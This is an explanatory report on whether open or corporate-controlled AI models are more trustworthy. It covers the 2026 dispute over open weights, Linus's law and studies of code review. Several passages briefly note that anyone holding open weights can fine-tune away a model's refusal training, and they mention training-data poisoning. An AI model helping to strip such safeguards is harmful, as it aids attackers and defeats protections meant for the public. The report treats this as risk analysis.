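# Open, crowd-built AI and corporate-controlled AI: which produces more trustworthy systems?

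## What is being compared: who builds a system, who can inspect it, and what trustworthy means

Companies, non-profit institutes and volunteer groups all build artificial intelligence (AI) models, but they differ widely in how much they let outsiders see. Some keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish it for download, and a few also publish everything that went into it. Supporters of publication say it makes AI safer because outsiders can find and repair faults, as they say happened with open-source software (the many-reviewers argument, also called Linus's law). Critics answer that anyone can alter a published model, that no one can recall it, and that a crowd of contributors leaves nobody to hold to account. Programmers have argued over a version of this question for decades, and in July 2026 it became a dispute over what the American government should allow.

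### What a model consists of

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in text as numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights or parameters, and calculates a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. Programmers don't set the weights by hand. Training starts with random weights. A program feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the word that really came next, and scores the error. If the model gave the right word a probability p, the error is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process throughout the training text, which for large models runs to trillions of words.

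That text is the training data. The program is the training code, which, broadly defined, includes the software that collected and filtered the data. Running a finished model requires only the weights, a description of how they fit together (the architecture) and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic. So a company can release everything a stranger needs to use a model while withholding most of what they would need to explain or rebuild it.

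Fine-tuning continues a model's training from its finished weights, using a far smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to train the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can use it to undo that training. Researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

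Some safeguards, such as refusal training and the effect of keeping dangerous material out of the training data, are part of a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. Others work only while the owner runs the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also screens queries for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can close accounts. Someone who downloads a model doesn't get protections of this kind. The difference also makes it hard to know whether a test measures the model itself or the safeguards around it. JJ Jasser, a professor of data analytics, asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest, and it declined to answer. But as Jasser (2026) pointed out in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, he had tested the Kimi app, whose filters may differ from anything in the underlying model.

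Weights are also much harder to read than software. People wrote the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, as text that anyone can read and turn into the same working program. A model's behaviour comes from a training process that even its creators struggle to repeat, as the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains. Inspecting a model therefore mostly means running it and watching what it does, or probing its weights with research tools that are still immature.

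### Two questions that get merged

Discussions of "open AI development" usually conflate who builds a system with who can inspect it. The builder decides what goes into the training data, which tests the model must pass, when it is released and what changes afterwards. If a company makes those decisions, the system is under corporate control, whether or not the company publishes the weights. A non-profit institute can also make them, as can a crowd, meaning many contributors with no common employer who coordinate their work in public. Many open-source software projects run this way, with one or more maintainers who decide which contributions enter the project and handle its bug reports.

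Systems also differ in who can inspect them. Sometimes only the builder can. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through an interface, where they send questions and read answers on the owner's terms, and the owner can log or refuse the questions or swap the model overnight. With an open-weight model, outsiders have their own copy of the weights, which nobody can take away. They can run any test they like on their own machines, watch the internal numbers while the model works, and fine-tune it. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either the training data or enough information to reassemble it. Outsiders can then trace a behaviour back to its source and, if they can pay for the computing, build the model again. A company can also show more to chosen outsiders, such as government testers, than to the public, so wider inspection need not mean publication.

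The table gives one example for each combination of builder and access. A dash marks a combination with no prominent example.

| Who can inspect it | A crowd builds it | A non-profit builds it | A company builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside | – | – | OpenAI's models in internal testing |
| Users of an interface | – | – | Claude (Anthropic) |
| Holders of the weights | – | – | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
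| Holders of everything | BLOOM (BigScience, a research collaboration) | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | T5 (Google) |

Two of these systems, T5 (2019) and BLOOM (2022), are old. Only the company column has an entry in every row, partly by definition, since a crowd that coordinates in public has to publish its materials to work at all. This makes it hard to tell whether openness makes systems safer. If BLOOM had fewer faults than Claude, the reason might be who built it or who could inspect it, and we couldn't tell which from the comparison. The two systems also differ in age and ability. A cleaner test would compare companies that publish their materials with companies that don't, so that access varies but the type of builder stays the same.

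Most of the argument in 2026 is about open-weight models, and the "open" models that made news this year were each built by a single firm. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, built Kimi K3 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July, but kept the training data and pipeline to itself, which is why Jasser calls it open-weight at best. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.3 for download in August. Outsiders can improve their own copies of K3, but Moonshot decides what goes into the next version.

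### What counts as open-source AI

Jasser's complaint is about the term "open source." The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, has maintained the definition of open-source software for over two decades. In 2024 it published a definition of open-source AI after years of discussion among people from more than 35 countries, Gizmodo reported. Under that definition, anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must supply, under suitable terms, the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

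The third item is a compromise. The developer must describe all the data, including where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered, and list whatever others can download or buy. The developer need not share data that the law forbids sharing. The Open Source Initiative defends this exception by pointing to medical AI, where a hospital cannot publish patient records but can describe them well enough for another hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own. Jasser and his co-authors set a stricter standard and want the data itself to be public. They count OLMo, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and LLM360's K2 (not Kimi K2) among a handful that qualify.

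Hardly any well-known model meets even the milder standard. When volunteers tested models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The Open Source Initiative treats these results as a learning exercise and does not certify models. The OSPO Alliance (2025) also lists IBM's Granite as non-compliant. Meta has not fully disclosed Llama's training data, and its licence restricts some commercial uses, such as improving other language models. Mixtral was released under a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but it fails because Mistral withheld the materials used to produce the weights. Half of the ten most-used models in a 2026 Mozilla survey carry an approved licence, but the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that this does not mean they meet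 the definition.

Llama also fails the definition because Meta forbids uses that might break the law or cause harm. BLOOM, which the volunteers thought would pass with a different licence, has a list of forbidden uses too. The definition requires that a system be usable "for any purpose", which rules out such restrictions even though they may do little to stop criminals. The Open Source Initiative says its definition neither guides nor enforces trustworthy practice, which it leaves to regulation and other efforts, so a model can be fully open source and still be untrustworthy.

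### Five parts of trustworthiness

"Trustworthy" is the vaguer half of the question. This report divides it into five parts, and a system may do well on some and badly on others.

A trustworthy system has few serious faults. A fault might be a tendency to give wrong answers about drug doses, or a vulnerability, which is a fault that an attacker can use (publicly catalogued ones get a CVE number). Faults can also come from poisoning, where someone plants material in the training data or feedback so that the model misbehaves later. The rate of serious failures under the same tests, run with the same effort, would be a fairer measure than the number of reported faults, because that number rises as more people look. Forty known faults found by a thousand testers may be a better sign than four found by ten.

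Trustworthiness also depends on whether faults get fixed, which can be measured by the time from report to repair and the share of copies in use that receive the repair. The owner of a closed model can replace it for every user in an afternoon. A company that has published a model's weights can publish better ones, but the old copies remain, and Perrigo (2026) observed in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that it is almost impossible to trace or destroy them all. However, anyone who holds a copy of an open model can try to fix it, while a customer who finds a fault in a closed model can only report it and wait.

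Outsiders can check whether a system behaves as its makers claim by rerunning the makers' tests and comparing the documentation with what the system does. How much they can check depends on their access. Jasser asked K3 to create an educational app about the major protests of history, and it produced one that ran from the Peasants' Revolt of 1381 to Black Lives Matter with nothing from China. He notes that this was one trial of a system that can answer differently each time. People with the weights can map what the model leaves out, but they would need to see the training data to tell whether the missing events were never in it, were lost when it was curated, or were suppressed later.

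To assess resistance to misuse, testers can measure how often a system complies with harmful requests, both as supplied and after someone has tried to remove its safeguards, and how much money and skill the removal took. The compliance rate alone can overstate the danger, because a model that only repeats what any library holds adds little. Marginal risk accounts for this by counting only the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out a framework for assessing it.

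The remaining part, that someone answers for harm, depends on the people and organisations responsible for the model rather than on the model itself. Evidence of it would include a named organisation with a legal duty, published incident reports, and cases in which injured people received compensation. Open development starts at a disadvantage here. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay in favour of permitting powerful open models by default, describes open developers as having no custody of their models and more diffuse responsibility for what people do with them. A company that sells access is easier to find, but that doesn't mean it will compensate the people harmed.

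### The public dispute of 2026

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, set off the dispute. It rivalled the best American models, and by late July anyone could download it for free. On 20 July, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build its own by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised the prospect of sanctions.

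On 24 July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter against restrictions. Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies among the signatories that day, including Microsoft and Palantir. By 3 August the total had passed 270, according to the letter's page, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Meta, Amazon, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face are on the list. OpenAI and Google signed after the letter was first published.

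Much of the letter is about economics, including cheaper access, more competition, and less dependence on a single supplier. The signatories acknowledge that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. On safety, they argue that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use, and that a broad community that can examine a model will find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. They support the second argument with the record of open-source software. But open-source software comes with its source code, and the signatories do not ask AI developers to publish training data or training code. They also do not propose that crowds build the models, and they describe the crowd mainly as reviewers and customers.

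Three days later Nvidia and others announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents. It had more than 120 member organisations by early August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The founding announcement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, is more moderate than the political debate around it. Nvidia wants both closed and open models, and accepts that people can misuse the open ones. The announcement's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, the largest model repository (a site where people store and download models, datasets and code), whose staff used an open-weight model for their investigation after closed ones blocked the work. *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), from the Linux Foundation, another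 member, concedes more: "Openness alone does not guarantee trust." It lists testing, safeguards, governance and human oversight among the things AI still requires.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, and others accused it of lobbying to hamstring competitors. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not address the threat, because the people who might mount a cyberattack or a biological attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the letter on access, competition and customer control, but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and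 that wide access necessarily favours defence over attack. He thought the reverse was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years even when all goes well.

Amodei instead wants tighter control of chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. His support for testing brings him closer to the signatories than the headlines suggested, since they also call for rigorous evaluation. But mandatory testing would block the release of any model that fails, and the signatories want no "premature restrictions". The real disagreement is over how many models would fail. In a late September report relayed by Newsroom America, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of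 cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it.

Everybody here has something to sell. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, went through several of the motives:

- Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models, and it also sells some to approved buyers in China, a trade that Amodei's first measure would end.
- Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers on which customers can run anybody's model.
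- Replit, a signatory that builds products on other firms' models, gains from cheap ones.
- Hugging Face lives by hosting models.
- OpenAI may want to keep officials out of decisions about which models a company can offer.
- Anthropic sells access to closed models, which free rivals undercut.

Motives of this kind are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't show whether the arguments are right. They also don't predict very well which side a company takes. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, as Anthropic does, yet both signed.

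Commentators with less at stake mostly avoid the extremes. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), software developer Simon Willison read the letter as an attempt to head off a ban and thought the worry about one was reasonable. In an MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argues for open models mainly as a way to prevent a mass concentration of power, which is more about who controls AI than about how many faults it has. The same article reports that many experts support staged release, in which a model starts closed and opens up as evidence of its safety accumulates.

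Some supporters of open weights suspect that AI safety advocates are organising the opposition. The blogger Scott Alexander, who belongs to their loose movement, found most safety organisations quietly neutral, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* he declares himself neutral too. He estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, which leaves some time to prepare for what the open ones will be able to do. Misuse by criminals troubles him more, but he expects the first serious incidents to be small and governments to clamp down after them, so he sees little point in putting political effort into a ban beforehand. He thinks the strongest objection to this is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

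## The argument that many reviewers make software safer, and whether it carries over to AI models

The companies that signed July's open letter took their argument about reviewers from ordinary software. The best-known version of it is in Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (2002), an essay he first published in the late 1990s. Raymond had watched Linus Torvalds build the Linux kernel with volunteers from all over the internet, and had run a smaller project, an email program called fetchmail, the same way. People usually quote his slogan rather than his argument, which relies on features of software that AI models may lack.

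### What Raymond claimed

Raymond's slogan, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", summarizes a claim about testing as well as reading code. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he wrote that if a project has enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. Torvalds pointed out to him that these are often different people, and that finding the problem is the bigger challenge.

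Raymond expected many people of ordinary skill to be better than a few brilliant ones at tracing subtle faults in code. Such a fault can produce several symptoms, and several routes may lead from a symptom back to the mistake, some much easier than others. An expert working alone may start down a hard one. If a hundred people start from different places, somebody will probably find an easy route, and the others can stop once the maintainer publishes the repair.

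He also thought that access to the source code improves bug reports. Users who can't see the code describe surface symptoms, leave out details of their own set-up and seldom explain how to reproduce the problem. Users who can see it may name the faulty line, and a developer can often fix it after a quick look.

Large teams normally lose a lot of time to coordination. If everyone has to talk to everyone, a team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs to keep in touch, or 44,850 pairs for 300 people. Raymond's answer was that volunteers on an open-source project hardly need to talk to each other. They send their reports and fixes to a core group, typically of one to three developers. This avoids the coordination problem, but the project then depends on those few people having time to read what arrives.

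The argument assumes that people look at the code, that they look in different enough ways, that they report what they find, and that somebody merges the fix. The first assumption is easy to take for granted. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"*, a 2006 blog post from a company with an obvious interest, rightly points out that being able to inspect code doesn't mean that anyone does. *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, adds that most users of open programs see them only from the outside, while finding the worst security faults takes knowledge of the code's internals. Reviewing a stranger's code is also harder than writing your own, so programmers produce far more code than anybody can check.

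Reporting loses people too. Kenneth Anderson (2000), in lecture slides on open-source development, passes on an argument from a writer named Cavalier: before anyone reports a bug, a user must be able to reach it, trigger it and notice it, and the effective size of the crowd shrinks at each stage. Suppose a program has 10,000 users. If a tenth of them use the faulty feature, a tenth of those trigger the fault, half of those notice and a tenth of those bother to write in, the maintainer gets five reports. (The numbers are invented, but it's easy to see how a program with thousands of users could end up with no reports at all.)

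Raymond's main evidence was Linux. If his rule were false, he argued, a system that complex, with so many people changing it, should have collapsed under undiscovered faults. Linux's survival shows only that a crowd-built system need not collapse. It might have survived because Torvalds had good judgement or because it attracted unusually skilled volunteers, and a project that collapsed early would not have been used as an example. Raymond also wrote, in the chapter *Necessary Preconditions for the Bazaar Style*, that a crowd can test, debug and improve a program but would find it very hard to start one, because volunteers need something that already runs.

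### How many reviewers it takes

Simple probability shows when more reviewers help. Suppose each reviewer independently has a probability p of finding a particular fault. One reviewer misses it with probability 1−p, and all n reviewers miss it with probability (1−p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1−(1−p)^n.

| Chance that one reviewer finds a fault | 100 reviewers | 300 reviewers | 10,000 reviewers |
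|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every fault | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% for every fault | 10% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% for every fault | 1% | 3% | 63% |
| 2% for half the faults, 0% for the rest | 43% | 50% | 50% |

A hundred reviewers can find most of the ordinary faults in a program and still miss almost all of the obscure ones. If only one reviewer in 10,000 would catch a particular fault, a project needs about 30,000 reviewers for a 95% chance that at least one of them catches it, and few projects have nearly that many.

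The bottom row shows what happens when reviewers share blind spots. The average reviewer is as good as in the top row, with a 1% chance of finding a fault picked at random. But nobody in the crowd knows how to look for half the faults, so the crowd never finds more than 50% of the faults, however large it grows. Reviewers might share a blind spot because they learned from the same textbooks, use the same testing tools, or all assume that somebody else has checked the dull parts.

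Differences between reviewers make a group more likely to find a fault. If each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of spotting it, the group finds it 63% of the time. If one person is certain to spot it and the other 99 never would, the average chance is still 1%, but the group always finds it. A small, varied group can therefore do better than a large, uniform one. Raymond relied on such differences when he wrote that a deep bug may be shallow to somebody with the right tools. Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* describes a familiar case in which one person tests a program until it seems very reliable, then a second person takes over and quickly finds more bugs.

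The software engineer Robert Glass called Raymond's slogan a fallacy in his book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*. One of his objections, as reported in the blog post *do many eyes make all bugs shallow* (2009), is that the depth of a bug has nothing to do with how many people are looking for it. That is true, but it's mostly an objection to the wording. Raymond had already granted that extra testers may not make the deepest bug any simpler for the developer. They only raise the chance that somebody has the right skills for it.

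Glass's point about diminishing returns is stronger. He cited research in which reviewers beyond the first two to four found new bugs at a much lower rate. The formula predicts a similar drop for easy faults: if each reviewer finds 40% of them, two reviewers find 64% and four find 87%, which leaves few for a fifth to find. So a result like this doesn't show that a crowd is useless against rare faults. It might equally mean that the reviewers shared blind spots, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the totals alone. Glass also complained that nobody had produced evidence for the slogan. As Adam Petersen stressed in a review of the book, Glass was not arguing that closed software is better.

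### Attackers read the code too

The argument so far assumes that the people who find faults want to repair them, but attackers may have the same access. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that anything that makes faults easier or harder to find does so equally for attackers and defenders.

Anderson's model assumes a program has many faults. Testing triggers fault i at some rate E_i, so the chance that the fault survives t hours of testing is e^(−E_i t). Testers find the frequent faults early and are left with rarer and rarer ones. Anderson added up what remains and found that, after long testing, the failure rate is roughly K/t. K depends on the code's initial quality, so for a given program, doubling the testing time halves the failure rate.

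Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every fault λ times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems.) With K = 1, λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a fault that the testers missed if the code is open. If the code is closed to everyone, the testers find only as many faults as they would in 2,000 hours with the source code. An attacker who had the source code would then need only about 2,000 hours to find a remaining fault. But this attacker doesn't have it either and works five times more slowly, so λ cancels out and the attacker again needs about 10,000 hours.

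Anderson said that this holds only in an ideal world. There must be enough faults for statistics to work, the faults must be independent, people must find them at random, and someone must fix each one as soon as it is found. Like the economists' theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue, his result is useful mainly because it points to the conditions that fail.

One such condition is that testers and attackers have equal access to the source code. If only the testers can see it, the attacker in the example needs 50,000 hours instead of 10,000. This is the best case for secrecy, and roughly what a company hopes for when its own staff inspect a closed product. Anderson expected the advantage to disappear for ordinary commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the code soon do far more testing than a few dozen employees with it. A company that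 does most of its testing in-house would keep more of the advantage.

Several of Anderson's other asymmetries favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully when they expect strangers to read their work, and users of open programs may send better bug reports. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about faults and to ship early. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had 10 to 20 times as many users. He inferred that better code or more effective testing made up for Linux's smaller number of users. The inference is loose because the number of reported faults also depends on how many people look for them, which doesn't necessarily rise with the number of users.

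Other asymmetries favour attackers. In one of Anderson's examples, a system has a million faults, each appearing about once in a billion hours. An attacker looking for any fault will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 faults, with about a 0.1% chance that they include the attacker's. Anderson also reports an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla. If faults are this numerous and unrelated, fixing one barely protects the people who install the patch, while attackers can learn from the published patch how to break into the machines of those who don't.

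Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) argue firmly for openness in *Increased security through open source*. They distinguish a system's security (how many vulnerabilities it has and how bad they are) from its exposure (how likely an attack is to succeed). Publishing the code adds no bugs, so security stays the same at first, but exposure rises because attackers can see existing bugs. After that, they expect users to find and patch different faults and share the patches, and programmers to take more care. With closed software, only the owner can issue a patch, and the owner may have gone out of business or dropped the product.

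Hoepman and Jacobs's best example is Diebold's voting machines. When the source code leaked, researchers found terrible programming errors in it, so secrecy had hidden the danger from customers without removing it. But Hoepman and Jacobs concede that publishing code doesn't guarantee that a qualified person will look at it, whereas attackers surely will. Their case is mostly reasoning, apart from a cited finding that open-source patches arrive almost twice as fast. They also assume that users can rebuild the system from its source, and they set aside embedded systems, which people usually can't patch easily. This matters for AI because users of an open-weight model can't rebuild it from source or patch it easily.

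### Openness in AI development

Bostrom considered the question for AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2017, before the language models now in dispute existed. By openness he mostly meant publishing source code and research promptly. He thought outsiders might correct developers' misjudgments about safety. Developers get plenty of feedback about whether their system works but much less about whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety. In terms of the table above, a company's employees may share a blind spot that hiring more employees won't remove. Apart from this possible correction, he thought that at first glance outside help makes no difference to safety, because outsiders who can make a system safer can also make it more powerful.

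However, Bostrom raised a drawback that Raymond had no reason to consider. If every developer has the same code, the race between them becomes closer. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of a system works. A developer with a long lead can stop for six months and stay ahead, but one with close rivals may lose its lead to a less careful developer. A safety measure that makes the system much slower creates the same problem. This matters less when a developer publishes a model well behind the best ones, because the leaders gain little from it.

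Bostrom also doubted that having many developers would lead to varied systems, because if they all build on the same code, their systems may share the same flaw. He favoured partial openness, in which developers share safety methods and let outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise the developers' plans. He called these conclusions tentative, and he had no data on the size of the effects.

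### Following one fault through a program and a model

Suppose a hospital's dosing program gives small children ten times too much of one drug, and a nurse reports it. A programmer searches the source code for the drug's name, finds a misplaced decimal point and corrects it. The maintainer reads the change, tests it and publishes a new version, which hospitals install.

Suppose a language model makes the same mistake. Its weights contain no line with the drug's name. A reviewer who has the weights can ask the question in hundreds of ways, find that the error appears only in Spanish, and see how the model's internal numbers change when it does. The resulting report is much better than the nurse's, but it still mostly describes the error's symptoms. The reviewer is closer to Anderson's outside testers, who could run a program without seeing its source, than to Raymond's co-developers. Researchers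 can measure by experiment how much the weights help.

Finding the cause is harder still. The model might have learned the dose from a misprint that many websites copied, or its training data might have included so little about the drug that it guessed. With a fully open model, the reviewer can search the training data for the misprint, but finding it wouldn't prove that it caused the error. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the misprint, which few outsiders can afford.

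The comparison with Linux is weakest when it comes to repairs. A programmer can fix a bug by changing only one line, but fine-tuning a model on corrected examples may shift a great many weights, and the new version could get other doses wrong. A maintainer can usually read and accept two programmers' fixes for different bugs, whereas two people who fine-tune separate copies of a model end up with two models. They can try to combine the changes arithmetically, but nobody can confirm by reading the result that both repairs survived, so someone has to test everything again. *Release Early, Release Often* sums up Raymond's law as the claim that debugging can proceed in parallel. For models, this is much more plausible for finding faults than for repairing them.

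Reviewers can instead send their failed tests and corrected examples to the builder, who trains the next version on them. This may well be the most practical option, but it leaves the builder in charge, and customers of a closed model can do it too.

The repair also has to reach the people using the model. This is a problem for ordinary software too. Anderson observed that most network attacks of his day used faults for which patches already existed. Published weights can't be recalled, though hospitals would at least want the corrected version. Raymond's users also wanted their bugs fixed, but if the fault is that a model helps people write malware, the person running the old copy may be the attacker, who has every reason to keep it.

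Anderson's theorem also leaves out an advantage that attackers gain from access to a model's weights. They can fine-tune away the model's refusals and use the altered copy to help with an attack, and review by others doesn't repair that copy. An attacker who changes their own copy of Linux still has to find a fault in the victim's copy to get into the victim's computer.

All this concerns the model itself. An AI product also contains a lot of ordinary code, such as the program that runs the model, the filters that check its answers and the software that lets it open files or send email. Faults in that code can be traced to particular lines, and maintainers can merge fixes. If the hospital had a separate program to check every dose against a table, and that program misread the units, Raymond's argument would apply as well as it does to any other software. Evidence that open review improves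 such code is therefore no evidence that publishing weights improves a model.

### Reviewers a company can hire

Raymond's rule covers closed software as well as open source, as Microsoft pointed out in 2006. It said that more than a million people had tested an update to Windows XP before its release, and that well over half of its 55,000 employees would probably try out its major products in-house. It also compared two imaginary projects with 500 users each: an open one with 5 core developers and 20 helpers, and a closed one with 50 developers and 50 testers. There's no reason to expect the open project to find and fix more bugs just because it is open. Microsoft was defending its own products, but the detection formula supports its argument, because the formula has no term for who owns the code.

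An AI company can hire testers, pay rewards for reported faults, or let chosen researchers examine the weights under contract. It can pick people with different backgrounds so they are less likely to miss the same faults. This could provide much of the fault-finding benefit of publishing the model without giving attackers a copy.

Hostile reviewers are harder to hire. Anderson thought that evaluators paid by a vendor were often much worse at finding flaws than the rivals and students who attacked the product after release. A vendor may also fail to fix a flaw once someone finds it. He and his colleagues once gave a vendor time to repair a flaw before they published it, and the vendor spent all of that time arguing about which department was to blame. In another case, vendors told customers that published attacks were "not important", and the customers did nothing. When a company keeps both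 its system and its test results private, customers can't tell how hard its reviewers looked or what it did with their reports.

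## What studies of ordinary software show about many reviewers

Open-source projects keep public logs of who changed each file and when, and public databases list the vulnerabilities later found in those projects. So researchers can check Raymond's claim against records that most companies keep private. Most researchers have looked for correlations in those records, and a few have run experiments.

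### Files that many people changed

In *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (2008), Meneely and Williams tried the first approach on the Linux kernel. Their 2009 follow-up became the best-known study of the question. They took the kernel shipped in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, identified the files later found to have vulnerabilities, and counted how many developers had changed each file before release. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely than the rest to have a known vulnerability, according to the abstract on Meneely's *Publications* page at the Rochester Institute of Technology. In 2010 the pair added the programming language PHP and the network traffic analyser Wireshark. In all three projects, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times more likely to be vulnerable.

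The table gives the samples from Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*. "Other" files have no known vulnerability.

| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 557 | 84 | 19 |
| Files studied | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Files with a known vulnerability | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Average developers per file (vulnerable / other) | 5.0 / 2.2 | 6 / 1 | 6 / 3 |
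| Average changes per file (vulnerable / other) | 14.2 / 4.0 | 18 / 2 | 13 / 4 |

The sixteenfold difference concerns very few files. In the dissertation's updated figures, 44.4% of the kernel files with nine or more developers were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the others. But only roughly 60 files had that many developers, and the vulnerable ones among them, about 27, made up just 9.5% of all vulnerable files.

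The result may have a simpler explanation. The table's last row shows that the vulnerable files had been changed several times as often, and any change can introduce a mistake. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of adding a vulnerability, whoever makes it. A file with 4 changes then has about a 4% chance of being vulnerable, and a file with 33 changes has about a 28% chance. The second file will usually have had more developers too, so vulnerable files would tend to have more developers even if the number of developers had no effect. Complex code also tends to need more changes and contain more mistakes. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, by Shin, Meneely and colleagues, found that complexity, the amount of recent change and developer activity were all associated with vulnerabilities, so it's hard to tell which of them is responsible.

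Another possibility is that when more people worked on a file, they found more of its faults. Part of the correlation might then reflect the benefit that the many-reviewers argument predicts. Meneely called files without a known vulnerability "neutral" rather than safe, because they might have had undiscovered ones. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025) warns more generally that researchers observe only reported security issues, so they can show that software is insecure but generally can't prove that it is secure.

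Counting flaws with automatic tools avoids some of this problem, because the tool examines every file in the same way. *Linus's Law*, a study of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, used such tools. In seven Java projects, it found more flaws where there were more developers, but it found no correlation in almost a hundred Python projects. However, the Python analysis used the number of copies people had made of each project as a stand-in for the number of developers, and many people copy a project without improving it.

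The pattern also appears in closed-source software. Meneely's dissertation cites a study of Microsoft's Windows Vista, which found that the parts many developers had worked on failed more often. He and his colleagues also followed one Cisco networking product for five years. Larger teams and steady team growth were followed by better quality, while accelerating growth was followed by worse quality. Adding people too fast seems to cause trouble, and companies can do that as easily as volunteer projects can.

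These studies all count contributors, or something close to them, but Raymond's slogan is about reviewers. Nine people can each add a few lines to a file without any of them reading the whole of it, and someone who reads it carefully and finds nothing may leave no trace in the log. A better test needs a record of who reviewed what. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, keeps one. In 2014 Meneely and seven colleagues analysed 159,254 Chromium code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that those reviews had missed. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Reviewers may have relied on each other to do the checking, or people may ask for more reviewers when a change already worries them.

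The same study found that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of vulnerability fixes. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 Chromium OS reviews that had caught a security defect with 374 that had missed one. Reviews were more likely to catch a defect when they took longer or when the two developers had often reviewed each other's work. Changes spread over many directories were harder to check, and reviewers who had done a great many reviews did worse, possibly because they had too much to do. Who reviews the code and how much time they have therefore seem to matter at least as much as the number of reviewers.

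### An experiment with hired reviewers

The records can't show what would have happened if more people had reviewed the same code. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) could test this in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* because they hired 30 developers to read through the same small web application, which had seven known vulnerabilities. All seven were common kinds of flaw, such as those that let an attacker type database commands into a form or plant a script that runs in another visitor's browser.

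None of the developers found all seven. The average developer found 2.33, or a third of them, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Edmundson and colleagues estimated that ten randomly chosen reviewers would have about an 80% chance of finding all seven, and fifteen would have about a 95% chance.

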